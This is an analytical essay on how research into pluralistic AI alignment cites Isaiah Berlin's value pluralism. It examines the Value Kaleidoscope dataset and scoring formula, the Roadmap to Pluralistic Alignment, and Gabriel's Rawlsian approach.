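# How research on pluralistic AI alignment cites Isaiah Berlin, and how faithfully

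## What Isaiah Berlin claimed and what pluralistic alignment means

Isaiah Berlin (1909–97) was an Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas who argued that human beings live for many different ends, and that some of these ends conflict in ways that no amount of knowledge or goodwill can remove. In recent years, machine-learning researchers working on AI systems that must serve people with different values have begun to cite him in passages about diverse values, cultures and opinions. The question is which of his claims they cite him for. He made several, and most of them go well beyond the observation that people disagree, which can be made without citing him.

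AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend and in keeping with human values. In one widely used technique for aligning large language models, the programs behind chatbots, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. This puts everyone's preferences on a single scale. If six raters in ten prefer answer A and four prefer answer B, a standard reward model scores A a little above B. A small gap between two scores may therefore mean that the raters disagreed or that they all found the answers nearly alike.

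Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems reflect many human values and perspectives instead of one average. Some researchers want a model that gives several defensible answers to a contested question. Others want one that a user can steer towards a particular religious or political outlook, or one whose answers to survey questions match the spread of opinion in a population. These researchers mostly focus on differences between people, whereas Berlin wrote about a plurality of values that can all be held by one person.

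Philosophers call Berlin's position value pluralism, the view that there are several genuine values and that none of them reduces to another or to a master value. Berlin himself called it "pluralism", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Isaiah Berlin*. Political scientists also use that word for a healthy spread of groups, opinions and power, so the two meanings are easy to confuse. Berlin did not build a philosophical system. He moved from philosophy to the history of ideas, and most of his remarks on value are scattered among essays on other thinkers. In a private letter of 1968, he called the unavoidability of conflicting ends his one genuine discovery.

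Berlin stated the position most fully in two works. *Two Concepts of Liberty* was his inaugural lecture at Oxford in 1958, reprinted in *Four Essays on Liberty* in 1969. *The Pursuit of the Ideal* was an address he gave in Turin in 1988, which The New York Review of Books printed that March.

### The five claims

Berlin developed his view by rejecting monism, the view that all values reduce to one or fit into one harmonious ranking. In the Turin address he recalled that nearly all the great philosophers he had read as a student assumed that every genuine question has one true answer, that a dependable path leads to that answer, and that all the true answers fit together into a single whole. He called this the Platonic ideal. Reading Machiavelli shook his faith in it. A republic on the Roman model needs citizens who are proud, brave and hungry for power, while Christian morality asks for humility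 and indifference to worldly success. Machiavelli observed that nobody could found such a republic on Christian virtues, and he offered no higher standard for choosing between the two moralities. This led Berlin to think that the supreme values of mankind might not all be compatible. He developed that idea into five claims, which are worth separating because a writer can accept one without accepting the rest.

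In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) claims that there are many genuine values. He writes that "the ends of men are many" and lists equality, justice, happiness, security and public order among the values that compete with liberty. He considers these separate values, not different names for the same one, writing that "liberty is liberty, not equality or fairness or justice or culture". He was answering people who restrict someone's freedom for the sake of equality and then describe the result as a higher kind of freedom. He also thought the number of values was limited, and said in Turin that ends are many but "not infinitely many", since they must lie within what he called the human horizon.

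Berlin also held that values are objective. "There is a world of objective values", he told the Turin audience, by which he meant ends that people pursue for their own sakes and that others can recognise as ends even when they do not share them. He did not hold the values of the ancient Greeks and had no wish to, but he could imagine living by them. Tastes are different, because if I prefer coffee and you prefer champagne, there is nothing further to discuss. The word "objective" can mislead, though. In a 1982 letter to the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, published in *More Explaining*, a collection of letters about his own ideas, Berlin said he was not an "objective realist about values". He did not think values existed apart from human beings. On his account, something is a value if a person could choose it as an end and other people could see the point of choosing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia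 of Philosophy entry finds his usage ambiguous, and critics have long disputed whether it keeps him clear of relativism. The entry also notes that whether values are plural and whether they are objective are separate questions, since someone might believe in a great many values and think every one of them a matter of taste.

Berlin argued in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* that some values cannot all be fully realised together, however wise the person pursuing them. "Some among the Great Goods cannot live together", he wrote, giving the examples of rigorous justice and mercy, and of the liberty of the powerful and a decent life for the weak. He regarded this as a conceptual truth, and thought the idea of a world in which all good things coexist had no clear meaning. The political theorist George Crowder uses the passage to argue against Hegelian hopes that history will end by fulfilling human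 purpose.

When Parekh described conflicts of value as inescapable, Berlin replied "not all, only some", and called the correction important. A student who wants to be both a first-class doctor and a splendid athlete may fail for lack of money, and money could fix that. But no social reform would remove the choice between love and power in Wagner's *Ring* or the conflict in Sophocles' *Antigone*, or let a person act spontaneously and by careful plan at once.

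Berlin also held that some values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for trading amounts of one against amounts of another. He rejected the assumption that all values can be "graded on one scale", which would reduce moral decisions to calculations a slide rule could perform. Rejecting it rules out an exchange rate between values such as liberty and equality and, as the Stanford entry explains, a fixed order of priority in which one value always beats another. He again qualified the claim, writing that human goals are "not all of them commensurable", which leaves room for some that are.

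Berlin's last claim is about what we lose when we choose. "Every choice may entail an irreparable loss", he said in Turin, and the 1958 lecture explains the loss with an example. Suppose I give up part of my freedom to reduce a glaring inequality. I may be right to do so, and Berlin says he would feel guilty if he were never ready to make such a sacrifice. The gain in justice may even compensate for what I gave up. But "the loss remains", because justice is different from liberty and more of one does not restore the other. A person can therefore choose well and still have good reason for regret. Berlin recommended compromise, balancing claims in each particular situation, and put avoiding extreme suffering first.

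A reader could accept that there are many values and reject the rest of Berlin's view. Friendship, knowledge and health, for example, might be distinct goods that a sensible life can combine without loss. So a researcher who cites Berlin only for the claim that there are many values reports him correctly, but cites the part of his view that his opponents would most easily accept.

### Incompatible, incommensurable, incomparable

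These three words look alike, and writers on Berlin do not always keep them apart.

A saver may want the highest interest rate and also want to be able to withdraw her money on any day, but her bank pays its best rate only on accounts that lock the money up for two years. Her aims are incompatible because she cannot have both in full. They are still commensurable because she can measure both in money and calculate exactly how much interest a year of easy access costs her.

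Now a friend gives her the manuscript of his first novel and asks what she thinks of it. She wants to be both honest and kind. No common unit measures the two values, so they are incommensurable. She can still decide case by case, although she could not write down a formula that would give her the answers. If he means to send the book to a publisher tomorrow and the last chapter makes no sense, honesty matters more. If he is dying and wrote it for his grandchildren, kindness matters more.

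Incomparability is a stronger matter, and it belongs to options more than to values. A violinist has two offers, a seat in an orchestra abroad and a teaching post in the town where her parents are growing old. After long thought she judges neither to be better. Are they then equally good? If they were, a small improvement ought to tip the balance, and an extra £500 a year from the orchestra would settle it. Suppose that it settles nothing and she is exactly as torn as before. Then the offers are incomparable: neither is better, and they are not equal either. (A sceptic will reply that one offer is better and she merely cannot tell which. The example does not refute him, but it shows what the claim of incomparability is.)

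The Stanford entry distinguishes three readings of Berlin's claim that values are incommensurable. On the weak reading, values have no numerical ranking but have a fixed order of importance, and Berlin plainly went further than that. On the moderate reading, there is no single scale or principle for comparing values, but people can still judge between them in particular cases. On the radical reading, values cannot be compared at all, and a choice between them comes down to preference or an arbitrary leap. The entry finds the moderate reading consistent with everything Berlin wrote, but the radical one hard to exclude, because he sometimes said that in the end a person has to "plump" for one side. His 1958 lecture supports the moderate reading. Berlin says there that liberty must be "weighed against the claims of many other values", which would be impossible if values could not be compared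 at all.

### Two towns

Value conflict and disagreement usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which one a researcher is relying on. Two invented cases show the difference.

The first is the unanimous town. After a run of violent attacks, its council proposes a night curfew. Every resident values both personal liberty and security, and cares about each as much as the neighbours do. When the council asks, everyone gives the same answer: impose the curfew, though we hate to lose our evenings.

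If disagreement between people is what matters, the unanimous town poses no problem. A survey would find one view, a reward model trained on the residents' ratings would represent them as well as anything could, and a method that looked for subgroups with different values would find none. On Berlin's thesis, the values still conflict just as much, and every resident faces that conflict. The curfew takes away something of real worth, and a unanimous vote does not restore it. Berlin makes nearly this point in his account of the French liberal Benjamin Constant: people who all consent to lose their liberty have still lost it. An AI adviser that told the town it had found the correct answer, with no loss to anyone, would be wrong about the town's situation even though it agreed with every resident.

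Berlin's own words support this use of him. In Turin he said that values may clash "within the breast of a single individual". A month after the address appeared in print, he went further in a letter to the philosopher Henry Richardson, who had credited him with stressing that different people hold different conceptions of the good. Berlin replied that if he had given that impression, he had perhaps exaggerated. He wrote that the values of people in one society do not differ all that much, and that the real problem is conflict "within a society which shares common values, or within the individual himself". This was a private letter and he may have been overcorrecting, but it is a very direct statement that disagreement between people was not his main subject.

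Taken alone, however, the opening of *Two Concepts of Liberty* gives some support to a researcher who cites Berlin simply for the fact that people disagree. Berlin remarks there that if people had never disagreed about the ends of life, his professorship in political theory could hardly have come into being. Where people agree on ends, he continues, only questions of means are left, and experts or machines can settle those. By this account, the unanimous town would be outside politics altogether.

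I doubt we should rely on it much, given what Berlin wrote later. He conceded to Parekh that all conflicts become conflicts about means "if the ideal of harmony is fulfilled". The unanimous town does not meet that condition, because its people agree but their ends are not in harmony. In the closing pages of the lecture, Berlin also places conflict and tragedy in human life "either personal or social". Still, he did not separate disagreement from value conflict as strictly as the example of the two towns does, and a fair reader of the AI papers should remember that.

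The other case is the divided town, where half the people want to keep the blue tiles on their old market hall and the other half want to destroy them, along with everything else that is blue. Those who want to destroy them have no myth about the colour, expect no pleasure or safety from its disappearance, and offer no other reason. The example comes from Berlin's 1982 letter, with the market hall added. In Turin he used a similar one, about people who worship trees only because trees are made of wood.

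If a poll showed that half the town wanted to destroy blue things, a model that reproduced the spread of local opinion would express the destroyers' view half the time, and a model that listed the perspectives in town would include it. Berlin would see no clash of values here, because the destroyers pursue nothing that anybody else can recognise as an end. The town therefore loses nothing of worth when blue things survive, though stopping the destroyers might take away some of their liberty. Berlin told Parekh that even a would-be murderer loses liberty when the law prevents him, and that it is right to impose the loss. Yet he also said that he could not regard creatures with an aim like the destroyers' as human, so it is unclear whether he would have counted their loss of liberty.

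"Nothing of value" is a much narrower category than "bad", and Berlin refused to place even the Nazis in it. He found their choices odious but intelligible, since they rested on false beliefs about supposed sub-men, and he thought it possible to understand such an outlook and still fight it to the death. Real political opponents therefore almost never resemble the destroyers of blue. Milder versions of the case are common in the data from which AI systems learn. Raters sometimes disagree because they misread questions, click carelessly, hold mistaken beliefs, or prefer one phrasing to another as they might prefer coffee to champagne, and none of these reasons need involve a second value.

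### Attribution and use

Two questions apply to every AI paper that cites Berlin. The first, attribution, is whether the citing passage describes his views accurately, judged against the five claims and their qualifications. A paper gets him wrong if it says he thought all values were incommensurable, or that all values were matters of taste.

The test of use is whether the method depends on Berlin's thesis. By method I mean what the researchers built or measured (the dataset, training objective or evaluation), not what the paper's introduction says. A simple check is to replace Berlin's claim with "people disagree" and see whether the researchers would have had to do anything differently. A method draws on the claim that values are incompatible if it would register a conflict in the unanimous town, and on the claim that they are objective if it would assess whether each side in the divided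 town is pursuing something worthwhile. Some methods rest instead on reasonable disagreement, the idea of John Rawls and Charles Larmore that sincere people will differ about the good life whatever the truth about value. Berlin is the wrong authority for these methods, even if the researchers quote him correctly.

| Verdict | What the passage attributes to Berlin | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
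| Accurate and used | At least one of the five claims, correctly stated | That claim; disagreement alone would not be enough |
| Accurate but unused | At least one of the five claims, correctly stated | Only that people disagree, or differ reasonably |
| Name only | Nothing definite enough to check, as when his name follows a general remark about diversity | Makes no difference to the verdict |
| Misattributed | A claim that he did not make, or one that he rejected | Makes no difference to the verdict |

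The verdicts in this report apply only to how papers cite Berlin. A paper rated "accurate but unused" may contain excellent engineering, and one that merely drops Berlin's name may describe a system closer to his thought than its writers noticed. Where his texts allow more than one reading, a researcher who adopts a defensible one has not misattributed anything. This matters because The Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library, on its *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, calls the lecture the most discussed and most contested of his texts and concedes that readers have found parts of it ambiguous or inconsistent. The radical reading of incommensurability is defensible, but the view that Berlin's pluralism is a theory about the variety of opinions in a population is not, since he explicitly told Richardson that the real problem lay elsewhere.

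## Value Kaleidoscope and the idea of many genuine values

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is one of the papers closest to Berlin's view, but it does not cite him. It describes a large dataset of human values and a model trained on it, and it appeared in 2024 in the proceedings of AAAI, a major artificial intelligence conference. The abstract defines value pluralism as the view that "multiple correct values may be held in tension with one another". Its example is a person who could lie to protect a friend's feelings and has to balance honesty against friendship. Berlin could have accepted almost all of this. He claimed that values are objective, which is close to "correct", and that some are incompatible, which is close to "tension". The conflict also takes place inside one person, which is where he told Henry Richardson the real problem lay.

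Yet Value Kaleidoscope does not mention Berlin in its main text, reference list or appendices. The philosophers Sorensen and colleagues credit are Bernard Williams, Charles Larmore, John Kekes, Michael Stocker, Ruth Chang and Jonathan Dancy, and they take a definition from an encyclopedia entry by Elinor Mason. The omission is not a fault, since a paper can state a position without naming everyone who held it, but it leaves no attribution to test. The test of use still applies, and it shows how much of Berlin's thesis a method can contain without citing him.

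The paper's definition of value pluralism shifts after the abstract. In the introduction, Sorensen and colleagues describe two people who decide differently because they value different things, or value the same things to different degrees. They call the idea that both decisions may be equally valid "value pluralism". When they summarise the philosophers, they write that different "views" cannot be reduced to a supervalue, although the philosophers' claim is about values. A little later they return to values, contrasting many normative values with a single one. They also distinguish value pluralism from political pluralism, which is what political scientists mean by the word, and from relativism, which holds that no moral system is more correct than another.

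These distinctions are useful, but Value Kaleidoscope then proceeds "without taking a hard stance on these positions". If the paper takes no stance on relativism, the word "correct" in its abstract adds little, because a collection of values that people hold would look the same whether those values were correct or only matters of taste. Taking no stance is a sensible way to keep an engineering project out of an old dispute, but it leaves Berlin's claim about objectivity out of the method.

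### Values for 31,000 situations

The situations came from entries that members of the public had typed into Delphi, an earlier AI system that gave moral verdicts on actions. Sorensen and colleagues started with 1.3 million entries and kept about 31,000, using a language model to remove those that were not actions or had nothing to do with morality. They gave each remaining entry to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and asked for "any and all potentially relevant values that people may hold", along with rights and duties. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each item and marked whether it supported the action, opposed it, or could do either. The whole process cost $1,043.80.

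The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 items (roughly 98,000 values, 49,000 rights and 72,000 duties), or about seven per situation. For a person who robs in order to eat, GPT-4 listed survival, well-being and a right to food in support, and security, justice and a right to property against. The values have about 4,200 different labels, but this is a count of wordings, since "financial stability" and "economic stability" both occur, so it has no bearing on Berlin's remark that human ends are many but not infinite.

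Sorensen and colleagues used ValuePrism to train Kaleido, a much smaller model with three billion parameters in its standard version. Kaleido can propose values, rights and duties for a new situation and explain how each relates to it. It also scores each item's relevance to the action and its valence, meaning whether it supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. To produce a full list, the system generates 100 candidates, drops those with low relevance scores and removes near-repeats.

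To train the model to score relevance, Sorensen and colleagues counted an item as relevant if GPT-4 had written it for that situation, and as irrelevant if they had borrowed it from another situation. They acknowledge that the model therefore learned something closer to whether GPT-4 would have mentioned the item than to whether a person would find it relevant. When they collected 18 human judgments on each of 700 items, the model's scores correlated weakly with the share of people who found an item relevant (0.25 to 0.31, depending on the size of the model).

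For the unanimous town and its curfew, Kaleido would very likely list security in support and liberty against, whatever the vote had been, because the method identifies the values that bear on an action regardless of who holds them. If the researchers had started only from the fact that people disagree, the obvious approach would have been to collect many people's verdicts on each situation and study how they varied, but they collected considerations instead. On the test of use, ValuePrism therefore draws on conflict between values more directly than a survey of opinions could.

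Value Kaleidoscope does not depend on everything Berlin meant by incompatibility. The largest cluster of situations in its dataset, ValuePrism, has 732 entries and is about stealing bread to relieve hunger. Survival and respect for property conflict there, but enough bread would end the conflict, and Berlin insisted that social reform could resolve some conflicts but not others. ValuePrism records both kinds in the same way. The method also does not depend on the claim that values are irreducible. A utilitarian could accept every list in the dataset and regard honesty, friendship and safety as routes to happiness.

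### What the annotators approved

Since GPT-4 wrote the values, Sorensen and colleagues had people check a tenth of the dataset. Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each item. All three approved the item 91% of the time and accepted its valence label 87% of the time. The workers could also add a missing value, right or duty, and did so 0.35% of the time.

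These figures are high, but they are less informative about particular items than they seem. Workers approved items in 97% of individual judgments. If the unfavourable judgments had fallen on items at random, all three judgments of an item would have been favourable about 91% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97), which is what happened. When workers objected, they mostly objected to different items. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.04. Sorensen and colleagues rightly note that kappa is known to be low when nearly all answers are the same, but the check still cannot reliably identify the bad items.

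The workers' instructions defined a good item as relevant, sensible and reasonable, and explained "reasonable" with a question: "Even if you disagree with the explanation, could someone else find it reasonable?" Berlin's test for an objective value, whether other people can see the point of it, is similar. If a value is objective simply because others can recognize it, then asking other people is the right way to look for objective values.

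But the workers were asked whether a value was linked to an action, not whether it was a value at all. If all three agree that justice counts against robbery, they have confirmed only that link. Most labels in the dataset, such as honesty, safety or compassion, are clearly values, but it is less clear that they are really at stake in the actions they are matched with. "Value Kaleidoscope" includes a sample output for "High-fiving someone because their dog passed away", in which Kaleido lists compassion and gratitude in support. Both are genuine values, but it is hard to see how either supports the high-five. A model that always offers a respectable value might likewise attribute freedom of expression to the destroyers of blue in the divided town, although they are not pursuing it.

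Sorensen and colleagues looked for this problem, which they compare to false balance in news reporting. They wrote a list of ten plainly bad actions, including genocide and neglecting one's child, and ten plainly good ones. Kaleido produced no support for the bad actions and no opposition to the good ones. They call this "limited evidence", which seems right for twenty extreme cases.

In a second study, Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 annotators, aiming to include marginalised groups, and asked them for their own views. They collected 31,000 judgments on 683 items in 100 situations. On average, annotators agreed with 81% of the items. Annotators reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, far more often than the Mechanical Turk workers had, although some did not say what it was. The researchers compared groups by age, gender, race, politics, religion and other characteristics, and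 found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests.

This is weak evidence that the groups agree. All the annotators lived in the United States, and the religious comparison included three Hindus and two Muslims. The tests also compared average rates of agreement, so two groups that each accepted 80% of the items would look the same even if they rejected different ones. The groups did split on some items. For example, 11 of 14 liberals and none of 3 conservatives accepted the claim that redistributing rich people's land to the poor might lead to more efficient land use.

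The 81% is more interesting from Berlin's point of view. ValuePrism's lists often contain conflicting items, so many annotators must have agreed with claims on both sides of the same question. That fits Berlin's letter to Richardson. The evidence is modest, because GPT-4 tends to hedge about what "may" or "might" follow, and hedged claims are easy to accept.

### The formula and the slide rule

So far the system only lists considerations. Sorensen and colleagues also describe a way of turning the list into a verdict on an action *a*:

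V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here *v* is a value, right or duty on the list, R(v|a) is its relevance to the action *a*, and V(v|a) is its valence. The formula multiplies relevance by valence for each item and adds up the products.

The code that accompanies *Value Kaleidoscope* returns three probabilities for valence (supports, opposes, either), which add up to one. The verdict therefore consists of three totals, with support and opposition added up separately. If valence were instead a single number, say plus one for support and minus one for opposition, a strong reason for an action and an equally strong reason against it would cancel to zero, as if nothing were at stake.

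In the paper's example of a lie told to spare a friend's feelings, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in its favor. The scores below are invented.

| Item | Relevance | Valence (supports / opposes / either) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's well-being (value) | 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.81 / 0.00 / 0.09 |
| Honesty (value) | 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.00 / 0.72 / 0.08 |
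| **Total of these two** | | | **0.81 / 0.72 / 0.17** |
| Duty to tell the truth (duty) | 0.7 | 0.0 / 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.00 / 0.63 / 0.07 |
| **Total of all three** | | | **0.81 / 1.35 / 0.24** |

With two items on the list, support has the highest total and the system endorses the lie, but adding the third makes opposition win easily, even though it covers nothing that honesty had not already covered. This could happen in practice, because the step that removes repeats compares values only with other values and duties only with other duties. For "Biking to work instead of driving", the code page lists a value of environmental sustainability, a right to a clean environment and a duty to be environmentally responsible. All three have relevance scores of 0.99 or more and full support, so one concern enters the sum three times.

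Berlin had no such system in mind in 1958, but he described the procedure closely. In the slide-rule passage, he adds that on a single scale, finding the highest value would be "a mere matter of inspection". For the table above, one could calculate the products with a slide rule, which engineers used for multiplication before pocket calculators, and add them by hand. The verdict would then be a matter of inspection. Berlin thought that this picture falsifies our knowledge that human beings are free agents, who have to choose between ends and cannot read the choice off a result.

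A more basic problem, which his objection does not cover, is that the relevance score measures roughly how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value. A scale of the kind Berlin rejected would at least measure how much each value matters. Scores of 0.9 for a friend's well-being and 0.8 for honesty mean only that well-being is slightly more likely to come up, not that it matters slightly more. The formula is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' definition of duties as weighty reasons that competing concerns cannot easily override, because it gives a duty no more weight than any other item with the same scores.

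Berlin (1958), in *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, a reprint of the lecture's closing section, also calls it "demonstrably false" that a single formula could harmoniously realise all human ends. Using this remark against Sorensen and colleagues would be unfair, because they don't promise harmony. Their formula selects a verdict and leaves open whether anything is lost.

Value Kaleidoscope introduces the formula as an extension of a system whose focus is "not on making judgments", and it restricts the dataset and the model to research, ruling out real-world decisions and advice. It also points out that a user can inspect how each value contributed to the outcome and give a weight of zero to any value that should not count. Because the list of values stays visible, someone who reads that the lie is wrong can still see the friend's well-being on the other side with a score of 0.81. This preserves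 some of what Berlin meant by loss, if the reader looks at the list as well as the verdict.

The scores also change with the situation. When Sorensen and colleagues add to "Leticia kisses Marco" that Marco is sick, health becomes relevant and counts against the kiss. So the formula sets no general exchange rate between honesty and kindness, and in this respect it partly resembles the judgment in particular cases that Berlin recommended. Berlin did speak of weighing liberty against other values, but the formula puts all the considerations in a case on one scale, and the highest total decides the outcome.

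Sorensen and colleagues tested the formula on four sets of moral judgments without training it for the task. On two sets it matched 78% and 75% of the judgments, where always giving the most common answer would match about half. On the other two it barely beat that baseline. Delphi, which was trained directly on such judgments, did better on all four.

A more promising use of the totals is to measure how evenly they are spread, a quantity called entropy. The lie with two items on the list has high entropy, since 0.81 and 0.72 are close. Sorensen and colleagues found that entropy tended to be high for scenarios that an earlier dataset classed as morally ambiguous, and for actions on which people expected others to disagree. Entropy thus preserves information about the conflict that a single verdict would leave out. But it would also be high if Kaleido were simply unsure about every item and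 divided its valence evenly, making the three totals equal.

### What researchers have done with it since

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares Kaleido with its own method for choosing answers that suit a particular user's profile of values. For this comparison, Adams and colleagues combined Kaleido's three valence figures into one score, counting agreement as 1, "either" as 0.5 and opposition as 0. An answer that Kaleido confidently marks "either" therefore scores 0.5, as does one on which it is split evenly between agreement and opposition. This may be harmless for picking the answer nearest to a user's target, but it removes the separation that kept the two sides of the lie apart. Adams and colleagues report that their own method matched the targets more accurately as the number of values grew.

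The original project has also moved towards differences between people. Sorensen's doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), follows its account of Value Kaleidoscope with work on value profiles, the subject of *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025). A value profile describes, in ordinary words, the values that could have led one person to their judgments. The profiles kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the examples from which the system inferred them, and groups based on them predicted judgments far better than demographic groups did. The dissertation's abstract mentions variation "between and within individuals", but these profiles mainly serve to distinguish one rater from another.

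Two 2026 papers treat the dataset similarly. *Labels have Human Values* treats ValuePrism as a set of subjective judgments with a value behind each one. ValuePrism pairs a situation with a value and a "support" or "oppose" label, much as if a rater who held that value had supplied the label, but GPT-4 wrote both the value and the label.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses ValuePrism to train a model that answers a social question from several perspectives at once. The paper describes the dataset inaccurately. It reports 218,000 situations, but there are 31,000 situations with 218,000 items between them. It also says human annotators assessed every perspective, but they checked a tenth. It calls the items "perspectives" and "viewpoints", while Sorensen and colleagues called them values, rights and duties. The difference matters for the unanimous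 town, where everyone values both liberty and security. An answer that presented liberty as one viewpoint on the curfew and security as another would suggest two camps of residents.

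## Political pluralism and reasonable disagreement in the Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same first author as *Value Kaleidoscope*, does cite Berlin. It was presented at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, and proposes definitions of what it would mean for an AI system to be pluralistic. Two of its terms, "steerable" and "Overton" pluralism, have since appeared in the titles of other papers, including *Steerable Pluralism* and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*.

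The Roadmap names Berlin in one sentence, in a short section that gives five arguments for pluralism. Some are practical, such as that users want to customise their systems and that a model trained towards the average rater treats differences between raters as noise. The fourth is that many modern societies regard accepting competing values and perspectives as a value in itself. In support, Sorensen and colleagues write that theorists have "extolled the benefits" of several kinds of pluralism. The paper cites Tocqueville, Berlin and Rawls for political pluralism; Thomas Nagel, John Kekes and Joseph Raz for moral and value pluralism; and Crispin Wright and Gila Sher for pluralist theories of truth. It cites Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* without a page number.

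### Which list Berlin belongs in

Sorensen and colleagues never define political pluralism. The term's usual sense fits Tocqueville well, since he admired the Americans' habit of forming associations, but it fits Berlin less exactly. Much of Berlin's lecture defends negative liberty, the area within which a person can act without interference, against rulers who claim to know what people would want if they were wiser. A society that protects this liberty will contain many ways of life, so it is fair to say that Berlin defended a kind of political pluralism.

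The trouble is that Berlin based his political pluralism on value pluralism. In the closing section of his lecture, he calls pluralism, with the measure of negative liberty that it entails, "a truer and more humane ideal" than the self-mastery that authoritarian movements promise. He considers it truer because human goals are many and always in rivalry, and people need room to choose among them because no scale can settle the choice. Sorensen and colleagues cite Berlin for political pluralism and Nagel, Kekes and Raz for value pluralism, so they credit him with the conclusion of his lecture and the other three philosophers with its premise.

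Boutland (2017) calls Berlin the first in a long line of scholars to argue that value pluralism and political liberalism belong together, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his defence of liberalism as closely related to his preoccupation with the role of values in human life. John Gray, Robert Talisse and Matthew Moore, whom Boutland discusses, object that if values are incommensurable, their plurality cannot favour any one of them, including liberty. If they are right, Berlin's theory of value cannot support his liberalism. Steinmetz, in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Reformation*, also finds Berlin's reputation as a liberal pluralist often in tension with his reputation as a historian of ideas, which includes his distinction between monism and pluralism. A scholar who knew these disputes might therefore deliberately classify Berlin as a political thinker, but the single sentence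 in the Roadmap does not refer to them.

According to Yumatle's *Pluralism*, every kind of pluralism assumes that human diversity will not go away. Political and cultural pluralism deal with differences that stem from habits, beliefs or interests, while philosophical pluralism also gives an account of where the diversity of values comes from, what it is like and how people experience it. Berlin gave such an account, so he belongs with Nagel, Kekes and Raz, whether or not he also belongs with Tocqueville.

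"Extolled the benefits" is an odd phrase to use of anyone in that group. A political arrangement can have benefits, but value pluralism is a claim about what values are like, and it is either true or false. Berlin did think that accepting it would make people less ready to sacrifice others to a grand historical ideal. But he regarded conflicts between values as a source of loss and sometimes of tragedy, and he did not recommend them.

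Two sentences after citing Berlin, Sorensen and colleagues contrast pluralism with the standard method of training on human ratings, which the philosopher John Tasioulas has described as "preference-based utilitarianism". Utilitarianism is a monist theory, so Berlin's objection to grading all values on one scale applies to it directly, but they do not make the connection. When they later mention, as a limitation of one proposed benchmark, that many pluralists think values are incommensurable, they cite an encyclopedia entry rather than Berlin.

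The Roadmap's attribution to Berlin is "name only". The sentence credits him with none of his five claims, but it doesn't misattribute anything to him, because the undefined term "political pluralism" covers some of what he defended. Someone who knew Berlin only from the Roadmap would learn that he favoured a diverse society, but not that he had a theory about values.

### Berlin and Rawls

Berlin and Rawls meant different things by "pluralism", though the shared word makes it easy to group them together. Rawls's "fact of reasonable pluralism" is that people in a free society who reason sincerely will go on holding different religious and moral views, and he thought any workable account of justice had to accommodate this. In *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, Larmore (1994) distinguished that fact from the thesis of value pluralism, repeatedly citing Berlin in the notes. In one note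 he calls Rawls's use of the word "pluralism" misleading, but adds that Rawls at one point seems close to acknowledging the difference.

*Illusions of Difference?* (Young 2002) quotes Larmore's definitions from the 1996 book in which he reprinted the essay. Pluralism is the conviction that "the human good is not one, but many", with forms that do not reduce to a single basis such as pleasure, freedom or knowledge. Reasonable disagreement is the expectation that reason tends to drive people apart on matters of supreme importance. Unlike pluralism, which is a thesis about values, reasonable disagreement is a prediction about what reasoning people will come to believe.

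Suppose a devout Catholic and a utilitarian serve on the same hospital ethics committee. The Catholic believes that every good finds its place in the love of God, and the utilitarian believes that every good comes down to happiness. Both are intelligent, sincere monists, and after ten years of meetings they still disagree about how to live. Rawls and Larmore would expect this disagreement. Berlin's thesis that there are several ultimate values with no common measure contradicts both members' views. In the unanimous town, by contrast, values conflict even though nobody disagrees.

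Larmore concluded that liberalism should not rest on pluralism. Reasonable people disagree about pluralism too, so a government that justified its constitution by Berlin's thesis would be taking sides against reasonable people who reject it. Pluralism would then be, in a phrase that Young quotes, "just another part of the problem". Larmore did not ask people to doubt their own convictions, since someone can think her view better supported than her neighbour's and still expect him, reasoning well, to reject it. He asked people who disagree to fall back on the beliefs they still share, and to look there for a way to settle the dispute or get round it.

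Berlin comes nearest to Rawls in the opening of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, where he traces politics to disagreement about ends. But Berlin went on to attribute that disagreement to the nature of the ends. Rawls could leave that explanation aside, because his argument depends only on the fact that people disagree and will continue to.

### An AI paper that starts from Rawls

Sorensen and colleagues cite Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) in their introduction. Gabriel, who worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind, explicitly starts from Rawls. He asks which principles an AI system should follow when people hold contrasting beliefs about value. He denies that the task is to find the true moral theory and program it into machines.

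He gives two reasons. First, no current moral theory is likely to capture the whole truth, because each has strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Second, a person who did find the true theory could not count on persuading everyone else by evidence and argument. Building AI on that theory would therefore impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. Only the second reason rests on Rawls's fact of reasonable pluralism. It would still hold if the first were mistaken, and so even if monism were true.

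Gabriel then looks for principles that people could accept as fair while keeping their different beliefs, and considers three ways to find them. The first is to identify principles that different traditions already endorse for their own reasons, with human rights as the leading candidate. The second is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own moral beliefs or their position in society. The third is to combine people's views, for example by voting. Someone who thought that all values reduce to happiness could take part in any of these. Adapting a phrase of Rawls's, Gabriel concludes that the problem of alignment is "political not metaphysical".

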